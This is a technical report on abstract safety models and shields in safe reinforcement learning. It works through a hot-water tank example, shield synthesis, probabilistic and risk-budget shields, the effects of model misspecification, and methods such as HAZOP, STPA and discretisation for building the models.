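# Abstract safety models in reinforcement learning: where they come from and what happens when they are wrong

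## What an abstract safety model contains and what "zero violations" can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. Over many episodes, each a run from start to finish, the agent searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid certain unsafe situations, and stricter versions require this from the first episode.

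Many methods that promise zero violations rely on an abstract safety model, a small description of the environment that keeps only what matters for safety. Researchers often use such a model to build a shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions before they take effect. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) stress in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield's guarantees hold only relative to the model. If the model omits something relevant to safety, the shield gives no protection against it.

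### Why trial and error is a problem

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximise the expected return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent does not know P at the start and learns what an action does by taking it.

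Exploration is harmless in a simulator but may not be on a real machine. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that the common exploration rules, which either pick actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically, have no mechanism for avoiding danger. Some mistakes are also permanent, because they destroy the agent or leave it in a state it cannot escape.

Subtracting reward for accidents can teach an agent only after it has had some, and even then the effect may be weak. In one demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, an agent flew a delivery drone between buildings while wind occasionally pushed it off course. Trained with only a penalty for crashes, it settled on the shortest and narrowest route, at a relatively high risk of hitting a building. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent on slippery ground beside lava that kept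 breaking the safety rule throughout training, even though its reward levelled off at a reasonable value.

The agent can't work out the danger for itself either. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) explains that an agent exploring at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label it undesirable. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls safe exploration without prior knowledge ill-posed, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about the unknown dynamics. For any untried action, some possible environment fits everything the agent has seen and makes that action fatal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that if destruction always remains possible, an agent designed to become optimal in whatever environment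 it meets will explore until something destroys or incapacitates it. The paper calls this a fundamental negative result.

It can take very little prior knowledge to recognize the safer option. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. An abstract safety model expresses such knowledge in a form that a computer can reason with.

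### The four parts, in a water tank

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds at most 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the inflow valve is open and not at all when it is closed. It flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way the designers do not know. The agent operates the valve and tries to save energy. It must never let the tank overflow or run dry, and it must hold each valve setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

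The first part of the model is the state abstraction, which maps full states to coarser ones and determines which variables the model ignores. A full description of the tank might include the water temperature and the heater's power draw. The abstract model drops both and keeps the level and the valve. In the drone example, Könighofer and colleagues say a safety model can leave out temperature and the delivery destination. Dropping a variable means assuming that two states which differ only in that variable are equally dangerous and develop in the same way as far as safety goes.

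The model also contains labels, which are the safety-relevant facts that the system reads off the current state. The tank has three: level below 1 litre, level from 1 to 99 litres, and level above 99 litres. Formally, a labelling function assigns to each state the set of basic statements that are true in it. Some authors, such as Alshiekh and colleagues, combine this with the state abstraction in one observer function from states to labels. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an abstraction map and a labelling function separately. This is useful because the two go wrong for different reasons: the abstraction is wrong if the designer forgets a variable, while a label can be wrong because a gauge is stuck.

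The transitions describe which states can follow each action. For the tank, they follow from the flow rates. In one second, the level rises by between 0 and 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by between 0 and 1 litre if it is closed. A model that lists the possible next states without their probabilities, as this one does, is called a transition graph. Other models add the probabilities. In the drone model, flying north from a certain cell takes the drone north with probability p and, because of the wind, into a building with probability 1 − p.

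Last is the safety property, the formal statement of what must never happen. Alshiekh and colleagues write the tank's property in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events:

```
G(level > 0)
G(level < 100)
G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)
```

G means "at every moment from now on" and X means "at the next step", which here is one second later. The first two lines rule out a dry tank and an overflow. The third requires a valve that is open now and closed one second from now to stay closed for two more seconds, and the fourth likewise requires a valve that has just opened to stay open. These are safety properties, which means that any violation shows up within a finite time and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. "The tank is eventually full" is not a safety property, because at any finite time it might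 still come true.

For the tank, people supply all four parts. Newer methods reduce this work but seldom eliminate it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities from sampled data because, they observe, designers seldom know the safety-relevant dynamics in practice. Their method still needs to be given the state abstraction, the labels and the safety property.

### Three claims that all go by the name "safe"

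The strongest claim is that no run ever violates the property. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) states this as the condition that the policy has zero probability of ever reaching a state with positive cost. Whether a policy meets this condition depends only on the transition graph. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this result for agents with a fixed allowance of damage per episode. If an estimated model agrees with the environment about which transitions and which damage are possible, it gives the same set of safe policies, however wrong its probabilities are.

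The absolute claim often cannot be guaranteed. A drone, for example, cannot rule out every collision if other aircraft behave erratically enough. The probabilistic claim is that the chance of a violation stays below some p. Könighofer and colleagues explain that this claim needs a time limit to mean much, because an event with a small chance at every step will happen eventually if the run never ends. It also matters what the probability limit applies to. They give a four-step example in which a risky action carries a 10% chance of disaster each time, and the permitted risk over all four steps is 10%. An agent that takes the risk once stays within the limit. But a shield that checks at each step only whether an acceptable continuation exists will let the agent take the risk every time, which raises the total chance of disaster to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Risk also adds up across episodes, so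 with a limit of 1% per episode, 10,000 training episodes may contain around 100 accidents.

The expected-cost claim is very common, and in most of its uses it is the weakest of the three. It belongs to the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), an MDP with a second signal, the cost, whose expected total per episode must stay at or below a bound c. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) uses a given abstract model and promises in its subtitle learning "without Safety Constraint Violations during Training". The paper defines a violation as an episode whose policy has an expected cost above c. It promises that the excess, summed over all episodes, is zero, but individual episodes can still cost more than c.

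In the paper's running example, each episode begins with a coin flip. On tails, the agent can collect its reward harmlessly. On heads, it can get the reward only through an action that does one unit of harm. Suppose the bound on expected cost is c = 0.1. The best permitted policy then takes the harmful action on heads with probability c divided by the probability of heads, or 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Its expected cost is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, exactly at the bound. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent does harm in about 100, but the count of violations is zero because the constraint limits only the expected cost.

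Averages can also hide how unevenly harm is spread across episodes. In an example by Castellano and colleagues, the agent chooses at each step between going left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and going right, which ends the episode. If the average damage per episode may be at most 5, the best policy that ignores past damage goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. One in six episodes then has no damage, about a third have more than 5 units, and about a sixth have 10 or more. If the limit of 5 applies to every episode instead, the best policy always goes left five times and then right.

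The claims do have a mathematical connection. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the inequality

P(the run ever enters an unsafe state) ≤ E(number of steps in unsafe states).

If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, an expected-cost bound of 0.1 implies a violation risk of at most 10% per episode. The coin-flip agent's risk is exactly 10%. A bound of 1 or more does not limit the risk at all, and Wagner and colleagues report that most earlier work uses positive bounds, such as 25 in the benchmark Safety Gymnasium. A bound of zero implies that the probability of a violation is zero. However, a low violation risk does not imply a low expected cost. For example, a robot with a 1% chance of falling into a pit and lying there for 100 steps has an expected cost of 1. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026)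 stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two formulations are not equivalent.

Such claims also differ in when they apply. Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by whether safety holds during training or only after the policy has converged. Wagner and colleagues' zero-cost condition sounds the strictest, but it applies to the finished policy, and they assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) imposes constraints that must hold with probability one even during training. Vignola and colleagues also cover every training episode, but they guarantee with high probability that the expected cost stays below the bound. A phrase like "safe exploration" can refer to several of these very different guarantees.

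### Conservative models and costly mistakes

No small model matches its environment exactly, and it does not have to. Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to be conservative, meaning that it must allow every behaviour the environment can show but may also allow others. In this report, misspecification means a difference between model and environment that breaks an assumption behind the guarantee. A conservative model that allows extra behaviour is inaccurate, but an absolute guarantee still holds.

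The tank example shows the effect of each kind of model error. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, up to 6 litres in the model if nobody draws water. The shield therefore lets the agent open the valve only at 93 litres or below (93 + 6 = 99), the limit that Alshiekh and colleagues report. If the real pipe can deliver 3 litres per second, the model is missing transitions. Opening the valve at 93 litres can then add 9 litres and overflow the tank, even though the shield has worked as designed. Suppose instead that the real pipe never delivers more than 1 litre per second, so the model contains superfluous transitions. The shield then stops the agent from opening the valve at 96 litres, although that would be safe. No water spills, but the agent has less freedom to save energy and so earns less reward.

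Errors in the other parts of the model can also make the agent too cautious or unsafe. For example, the agent may avoid safe states that are labelled dangerous, or enter dangerous states that are labelled safe. When the model includes probabilities, adding outcomes no longer guarantees that it is more cautious. If a real action causes a crash 10% of the time and the model gives half the probability to an imaginary harmless outcome, the computed risk may drop to 5%. A probabilistic model is conservative only if the risk computed from it is never below the true risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues aim for this by using a robust Markov decision process, which allows a set of possible values for the transition probabilities, and planning for the worst of them.

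A model can also be too cautious. If it allows for so many possible outcomes that some situation has no safe action, nobody can compute a shield for it. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements if possible. An error that at first only reduced reward can then make the system less safe, because the designers have loosened the safety property to get it running.

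## How a shield turns the model into a guarantee

A computer can build a shield before the agent takes its first step, because the calculation needs only the abstract model and the safety property, not the reward or the learning algorithm. Alshiekh and colleagues set the calculation up as a game between the system, which chooses the actions, and the environment, which chooses what happens next and tries to cause a violation. A position is safe if the system can avoid a violation forever from there, whatever the environment does. The shield keeps the game in safe positions.

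### From two automata to a list of allowed actions

The first step is to turn the safety property into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one label and one action per time step and changes state based on them. A violation sends it to an error state. The other states must record whatever part of the past the property depends on. For the water tank, this is how long the valve has held its setting, and six states are enough to record it: open for one second, for two, or for three or more, and the same for closed. Closing a valve that has been open for only one second leads to the error state, and so does a level below 1 litre or above 99.

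A second automaton represents the abstract model. It reads the same labels and actions, but its error state means that the environment has done something the model rules out. The tank model has 100 ordinary states, one for each one-litre band of water level. With the valve open, the level can stay in its band or rise by one or two bands per second. With the valve closed, it can stay or fall by one band. Anything else leads to the error state. The model is a valid abstraction if no run of the real environment leads to the error state, which is the formal version of "conservative".

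The third step combines the two automata into one game, whose positions are pairs of states. The game for the tank has 6 × 100 = 600 ordinary positions, plus one for a violation and one for any departure from the model, which gives the 602 that the paper reports. In each turn, the environment picks a label, the system picks an action, and both automata move.

The computer then looks for the winning region W, the set of positions from which the system can avoid a violation forever. Könighofer and colleagues describe the standard method, a backward search that starts with the positions where a violation has already happened. It adds every position from which the environment can force the game into that set whatever the agent does, and repeats this until no more can be added. The remaining positions form W. In their drone example, the first pass adds a cell next to a building, because the wind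 can push the drone into the building whether it flies north or east. Later passes add cells from which the wind can force a crash in two steps, then three. The search time grows only linearly with the size of the graph.

The shield's rule follows directly. If g is the current position, l the latest label and δ(g, l, a) the position that follows action a, the allowed actions are

allowed(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) is in W }.

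The tank's lower limit shows how this rule prevents violations in advance. Suppose the level is between 3 and 4 litres and the valve has been open long enough that closing it breaks no rule. Closing it means three seconds without inflow, and in the model up to 3 litres may flow out in that time, which would leave less than 1 litre. The shield therefore blocks the action three seconds before the level could fall too low. It does this even if nobody would have drawn any water, because the model allows for the possibility that someone does.

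### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield (Alshiekh and colleagues call it "preemptive") gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, which is mathematically the same as deleting the unsafe actions from the Markov decision process. A post-shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it with an allowed action if it is not on the list. Both apply the same rule, so they give the same safety guarantee, but they affect learning differently.

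Pre-shielding is simple if the learning algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that versions of two popular algorithms, proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, accept one. A post-shield works with almost any agent, including one that has finished training and has no information about the shield. But when the shield replaces an action during training, the designer has to decide which action to credit with the reward. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that was actually taken. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the rejected action or giving it the same reward as its replacement. Neither option ensures that the final policy is safe on its own, so the shield has to stay on after training.

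The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only the shielded agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for corrected ones found the optimal path. The others settled on worse paths.

An algorithm that converges to an optimal policy in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges with a shield if the learner has access to the shield's state as well as the environment's, and if the shield's rule for replacing actions stays fixed. It then converges to the best policy that the shield permits.

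### Why the shield is correct if the model is

The proof is short. Suppose the game starts in W. Whatever label the environment produces, the definition of W ensures that at least one action leads to another position in W. The list of allowed actions is therefore never empty, and every action on it keeps the game in W. In each position in W, either the property automaton is outside its error state or the model automaton is inside its own. It follows that

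property violated at step t ⟹ model violated at some step u ≤ t.

If the model is conservative, the environment never violates it, so the agent never violates the property.

This argument depends on the abstract model in several places. Both automata follow the run through its labels, so the proof is about gauge readings, and it extends to the water in the tank only if the gauge is right. The starting position must lie in W, which depends on what the model allows to happen. The claim that a safe action always remains is also about positions in the model. The final step, from the implication to "no violations", assumes without proof that the model is conservative. The proof does not, however, use probabilities or assume anything about how well or how quickly the agent learns.

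Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, they construct an environment that fits the model and everything observed so far. In that environment, the action creates a risk of violation that no later choice can remove. The construction gives equal probability to every next label that the model permits. Each superfluous transition in the model therefore adds an environment that the shield must guard against, and nobody can relax the shield without first improving the model.

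In the paper's experiments, the shielded agents committed no violations. A simulated car without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. But the researchers built the grid-world shields from what they call a precise abstraction, so those runs test the construction and its effect on learning, not what happens when the model is wrong.

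### Outside the model, everything is allowed

Anyone who sets up such a game has to decide who wins if the environment makes a move that the model forbids. Alshiekh and colleagues give the win to the system, reasoning that it only has to work correctly in environments that conform to the model. They merge all the positions that follow a forbidden move into a single "paradise state", from which the system always wins. If a forbidden move counted as a loss for the system instead, the environment could win at any moment, for example by making the tank jump from 50 litres to 90. The system would then have no winning positions, and there would be no shield.

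A side effect of this choice is that the shield in effect switches off as soon as there is evidence that the model is wrong. The shield allows an action if the next position is in W. The paradise state is in W, and every action from it leads back to it, so once a run reaches that state, the shield allows every action for the rest of the run. In the conference version of the paper, Alshiekh and colleagues add a remark to the proof stating that the shield corrects dangerous actions as long as the model accepts the run so far.

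This is a known weakness of specifications of the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold". *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out that a system can satisfy such a specification by forcing its environment to break the assumptions. One further goal the paper proposes is "Never Give Up!", which means that a system that cannot meet its guarantees against every behaviour of the environment should still try to meet them when it can. The paradise state does not help achieve this goal.

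In the earlier water tank example, the agent opens the valve at 93 litres, the highest level the shield permits, and the pipe delivers more than the model allows. If nobody draws water, the tank overflows whether the inflow is 2.4 or 3 litres per second.

| Seconds after opening | Highest level in the model | Level at 3 litres per second | Level at 2.4 litres per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
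| 1 | 95 | 96 | 95.4 |
| 2 | 97 | 99 | 97.8 |
| 3 | 99 | 102 (overflow) | 100.2 (overflow) |

Whether the shield could detect the problem in time depends on its labels, which the paper describes inconsistently. The text lists only three: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99, and above 99. Readings of 96 and 99 litres both get the middle label, so the shield would get no unusual label until the tank overflowed. But a shield with only these labels could not distinguish 93 litres from 50, so it could not enforce a limit at 93. The paper's diagram of the tank model uses one-litre bands, which fit the count of 602 positions.

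With one-litre bands, an inflow of 3 litres per second contradicts the model after one second, because the level has risen three bands, from 93 litres to 96, and the model allows a rise of only two. The tank will not overflow for another 1.3 seconds. Closing the valve now would keep the level at 96 litres but would break the three-second rule that protects the valve. The shield, now in its paradise state, lets the agent either close the valve or leave it open, so it doesn't use the available information to prevent the overflow.

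With an inflow of 2.4 litres per second, no reading contradicts the model until the overflow. The level moves from band 93 to 95 and then to 97, and the model permits both moves. The bands are fine enough to reveal a 50% error in the flow rate but too coarse to reveal a 20% error, although either error causes an overflow.

Designers can choose a different reaction. Könighofer and colleagues say that a shield needs a fallback for runs that end up outside the winning region. The fallback could be a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. At 96 litres, with the valve one second into its three, the tank is outside that region, because two more seconds of inflow could bring it to 100. A fixed rule to close the valve would prevent an overflow, but a rule that picks the action with the lowest modelled risk might not. Closing early would certainly break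 the three-second rule, whereas leaving the valve open might not cause an overflow, so if the property treats all violations alike, the lowest-risk action is to leave it open. The contradictory reading could also trigger an alarm, which is the idea behind model monitors.

### Limits on risk at each step

The shield described so far blocks an action if it could lead to a violation, however improbable. In a windy city this may leave a drone with nowhere to fly. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore let the shield weigh probabilities. The abstract model must now supply them as well as the list of possible transitions. From these, a computer works out the lowest achievable chance of a violation within the next h steps:

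risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1), summed over the next states s′

risk(s, h) = the smallest risk(s, a, h) over all actions a

Unsafe states have a risk of 1, and all others have a risk of 0 once no steps remain. Jansen and colleagues allow an action if δ · risk(s, a, h) ≤ risk(s, h), where δ is between 0 and 1. The shield allows every action at δ = 0, actions up to twice as risky as the safest one at δ = 0.5, and only the safest actions at δ = 1. Könighofer and colleagues instead allow an action if its risk is at most a fixed threshold ε. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule, and its shield allows only the safest actions when every action exceeds the threshold.

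Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They learned a model of the ghosts' behaviour from observation and used it to predict ten steps ahead. Over 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 4% of games without the shield and 84% with it. The shield raised the win rate from 4% to 40% with two ghosts in a larger maze, and from 1% to 7% with three. With four ghosts the agent won no games either way, although the shield improved its average score from −129 to 340. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the agent from being surrounded by three or four ghosts. Looking further ahead makes the predictions less reliable, because errors in the learned model accumulate.

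Even with a perfect model, these shields can allow more total risk than their limit. In the earlier four-step example, a 10% limit led to a 34% chance of disaster even though every probability was exact. This happens because risk(s, a, h) assumes careful play after the current action, and the shield repeats that assumption at every step. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may violate the safety property with high probability.

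The version with δ has a further problem, because its limit depends on the risk of the safest action. If that action carries no risk, the shield blocks every action that carries any, just as an absolute shield would. But if the safest action has a 40% risk, a shield with δ = 0.5 permits actions with a risk of up to 80%.

Jansen and colleagues mention the stricter alternative of assuming the worst about the agent's later choices. A threshold on the risk calculated this way would limit the actual risk, but it could leave some states with no allowed action. A shield could also take past risks into account. Könighofer and colleagues decide against this because such a shield blocks actions on account of earlier risks even when those turned out well, and because these methods tend to be conservative and hard to compute. Their first reason is sound, since an agent that took a risk and survived is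 in the same situation as one that arrived there safely. But a guarantee that at most 10% of runs will end in disaster is made before anyone knows how the risks turn out, and a threshold at each step is not enough to ensure it.

Such thresholds can still be useful. In Könighofer and colleagues' demonstration with a drone in the wind, lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. With thresholds of 3% and 5%, the agent learned faster and collected more reward than it did with no shield or with one that permitted no risk. Even with better probability estimates, though, a threshold applied step by step ignores past risk. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, plans for the worst case within estimated probability ranges but still applies its threshold this way.

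### Keeping a risk budget

A shield has to keep track of the risk the agent has already taken in order to limit the total risk of a run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) illustrates this with a run through three states. In each of the first two, the agent can choose between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. In the third, a 10% chance is unavoidable. Suppose the limit for the whole run is 20%. A shield with a 20% threshold at each step allows the risky action in the first state, because the total risk is 1 − 0.9² = 19% if the agent chooses the safe action in the second. In the second state, the shield ignores the risk already taken, so it makes the same calculation and allows the risky action again. The total risk is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, which exceeds the limit.

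Their "optimistic" shield keeps a running tally of the risk added beyond the minimum. The lowest possible risk for the whole run is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2, so the tally may not exceed 0.1. The first gamble raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.19, which adds 0.09 to the tally. The second would add the same amount again, but only in the 90% of runs that get that far, so it would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081. This would bring the tally to 0.171, so the shield blocks the second gamble and the total risk stays at 0.19.

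This works when there is only one path, but not when chance decides between several. Suppose a run starts with a coin flip, the agent then chooses between a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of disaster is 50%. Choosing the fatal action only on heads gives a probability of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is exactly the limit, and choosing it only on tails gives the same. In any run, the shield checks only the side that came up, so it allows the fatal action on both heads and tails. A policy that always chooses the fatal action therefore ends in disaster every time.

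Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a Markov decision process in which no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy alone. Under the 50% limit, a policy that takes the fatal action only on heads is safe, and so is one that takes it only on tails. A shield that interferes with neither must allow the fatal action on both sides, so it also allows an unsafe policy that takes the action every time. When the limit is zero, there is no permitted risk to divide and the conflict disappears, which is why the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues can be both safe and minimally restrictive.

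A shield with a limit above zero has to divide the risk between the branches in advance. It can allow the fatal action with probability up to p on heads and up to 1 − p on tails, for a total risk of at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Heck and colleagues build such shields by starting with one that allows only the safest actions, then going through choices that agents have tried to make. They add a choice only if the worst policy that the enlarged shield permits stays within the limit. An online version does this after each training episode. Updating in the middle of an episode would make the shield unsafe again, because it could then allow the fatal action on whichever branch the agent had reached.

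They compared their online shield with a step-wise shield that limits how much riskier an action may be than the safest one. The table shows four of their results. The "greedy" agents pursue reward without regard for safety.

| Task and agent | Limit | Risk without a shield | Risk with step-wise shield (actions allowed) | Risk with online shield (actions allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy | 5% | 47.9% | 47.9% (about 100%) | 4.7% (83.9%) |
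| Drone, random | 1% | 96.2% | 5.2% (83.9%) | 0.0% (72.1%) |
| Drone, greedy | 20% | 24.0% | 24.0% (about 100%) | 16.0% (53.8%) |
| Larger drone task, greedy | 20% | 91.2% | 13.9% (91.5%) | 19.7% (73.3%) |

In the first and third rows, the step-wise shield did practically nothing. In the last row it had less risk and interfered less than the other shield, but only a separate check of the total risk could have shown that it would stay within the limit. The online shield's guarantee requires extra memory and data. It needed up to about 430 megabytes more memory than the simulator alone, and the offline version typically took about 40,000 construction steps to get close to its final level of permissiveness.

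Another approach makes the remaining budget part of the state and leaves it to the agent to divide. *ProSh* (2025) pairs each state with the expected cost that the agent may still incur, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also carry a budget from state to state. In a simplified form, an agent in state s with budget y chooses an action a and a budget y(s′) for each possible next state, subject to two conditions:

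Σ P(s′ | s, a) · y(s′) ≤ y

y(s′) ≥ the lowest achievable risk from s′

Under the first condition, the budgets the agent assigns to the next states cannot average more than its current budget. The second condition requires each of those budgets to be one that some policy can meet, and an unsafe state needs a budget of 1. Working backwards from the end of the run, we can show that the chance of disaster from any state is at most its budget, so a run that starts with a budget of 0.2 has at most a 20% risk. In the coin-flip example, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to heads and 0 to tails, but it must do so before the coin lands, so the shield no longer depends on a guess about what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

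All these calculations depend on P, so a budget needs more from the model than an absolute shield does. Heck and colleagues assume the whole Markov decision process is known. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees safety throughout training by adding safety information to the state, but it assumes the safety dynamics are known. If each 10% risk in the three-state example were really 20%, the optimistic shield would still allow one gamble, and the total risk would be 1 − 0.8² = 36% instead of the guaranteed 20% or less. The robust model of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues guards against such errors as long as the true probabilities lie inside its set.

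## How people write these models

Every calculation in the previous section starts from an abstract model. Researchers can infer parts of this model from demonstrations or learn them from interaction data, but they usually start by writing a model by hand. They draw on hazard analysis, physics and what they know about the task, using these sources for different parts of the model. For example, someone who has seen a camera above a doorway knows that walking through may lead to detection, but not how often it does.

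### Turning partial knowledge into a small decision process

Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017), in *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, build such a model from limited knowledge of a building. An agent searches the building for six flags and then heads for a goal area. Security cameras watch four of the doorways, and detection ends the run. The agent's owners require it to have at least a 75% chance of reaching the goal and to collect more than two flags on average.

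The agent moves one grid square at a time, which gives the full problem 14,976 states. For the abstract model, the researchers kept only the rooms and halls, the passages between them, the cameras and the flags collected so far. Moving from one room to the next became a single action. With seven locations and 2⁶ possible combinations of flags, the abstract model has 7 × 64 = 448 states. One of its rules, in simplified form, is:

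```
in room A, going to hall A:
    probability 0.94  →  hall A
    probability 0.06  →  captured
```

The researchers used a model checker called PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a policy is to meet a requirement. The abstract model has about 4 × 10⁹⁹ policies. They drew 10,000 at random and found that 14 met both requirements. They then trained the agent under three of those 14. The abstract policy determines which rooms the agent may enter, and the agent learns the rest, such as where the flags are and where best to cross each doorway.

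Without any restriction, the agent reached the goal in 72% of test runs after 20 million training episodes and earned a reward of 4.01. Under the least cautious of the three policies, it needed 100,000 episodes, reached the goal in 78% of runs and earned 4.5. Under the most cautious policy, it reached the goal in 90% of runs but earned only 2.85. All three results matched the model's predictions.

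That match depends on an optimistic choice. The camera between room A and hall A detects the agent 18% of the time in direct view, 12% in partial view and 6% at the hidden edge of the doorway. The model uses only the 6% figure, because a fully trained agent will have learned to cross at the edge. Such an agent gets into room A and back out undetected with probability 0.94², or about 88%. An agent that has not yet found the edge may cross in direct view both times, which lowers the probability to 0.82², or about 67%, below the required 75%. Mason and colleagues acknowledge that a suboptimal policy may not be safe. Their guarantee therefore covers the finished policy, and the model is not conservative during training.

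Modellers may have to rely on judgement when nobody has measured a probability. In a second example, a system prompts people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands and calls a caregiver if they make too many mistakes. The researchers chose the chances of progress and relapse based on how complex each step is. They derived the requirement from how often they wanted a caregiver to step in, which was about once every one to four days. At five hand-washes a day, that means a probability between 1/20 and 1/5 per wash.

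In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, Mason (2018) tested what happens when such numbers are wrong. He put random errors into up to four of the model's transition probabilities and into some of its rewards, trained an agent under a policy computed from the faulty model, and checked whether the agent met the requirements. If it did not, he corrected the model with observed values and started again. This recovered a safe policy in all 30 hand-washing trials and in 26 of the 30 building trials, 16 of them after a single correction. In the other four building trials, an extensive search found no safe policy, and there may not have been one.

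The method reveals an error only after an agent has trained on the faulty model and turned out to be unsafe, so it suits a simulator better than a real building. It also cannot add a state that the author forgot. Mason wrote unknown doorways into the model in advance with a 100% chance of capture, so that no acceptable policy would use them. This default is cautious, but an agent that never uses a doorway collects no data about it, so the entry may stay wrong until somebody corrects it from another source.

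### Finding the hazards

The author of a model has to work out separately which dangers to include, and safety engineers have older methods for this. One is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the chemical industry developed in the 1960s. A team goes through a design part by part and combines each quantity with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For the inflow pipe of the water tank, "more flow" leads the team to ask whether the pipe could ever deliver 3 litres per second, which is the missing transition that caused the overflow in the earlier example. "Reverse flow" leads them to ask whether water can siphon back into the pipe. If it can, the level can fall quickly while the valve is open, and the tank model has no such transition either.

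Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the controller instead. For each command, the analysts ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or keeps it up too long. For example, a "close the valve" command could cause an overflow if it comes too late, or wear the valve if it comes within three seconds of opening. The analysts then ask what could lead the controller to make each mistake. One possible cause is a gauge stuck at 50 litres, which is a fault in the labels.

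The result is a list in ordinary language, which somebody still has to translate into states and formulas. The list doesn't need to include how early to act, because the shield calculation determines that. Neither method supplies probabilities or can prove that the list is complete.

### Physics, and cutting it into cells

For the tank, adding up flow rates is enough. Vehicles and aircraft need differential equations, which describe how position and speed change continuously. Many programs that compute shields need a finite list of states, so designers cut each continuous quantity into cells, like the tank's one-litre bands. They must then decide, for each cell C and action a, which cells can come next. The correct answer is every cell that overlaps the set

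reach(C, a) = { f(x, a, w) : x in C, w in W }

Here f is the physical law for one time step, x is the exact starting state and w is a disturbance, such as the amount of water people draw. W contains every disturbance the designers want to allow for.

A designer can either prove which cells this set touches or estimate them by simulating from sample points, but the estimate can miss cells and so undermine the guarantee. Suppose the net inflow with the valve open can be anything from 0 to 2.1 litres per second, slightly more than in the original tank. A level in band 93 (at least 93 litres but less than 94) can then end up anywhere from 93 to just under 96.1. Interval arithmetic therefore proves that the water can rise three bands, to band 96. A designer who instead simulates starting levels of 93, 93.25, 93.5 and 93.75 at the greatest inflow will see no level above 95.85 and wrongly conclude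 that the water can rise at most two bands.

Random sampling can fail in the same way. The larger rise occurs only when the level is above 93.9 and the inflow is above 2 litres per second. If the designer draws both values uniformly, about 0.24% of samples will show it, so 1,000 samples have a 9% chance of missing it. Over a hundred bands, about nine would lack a transition. A shield built on this model may work well in tests, but its absolute guarantee no longer follows.

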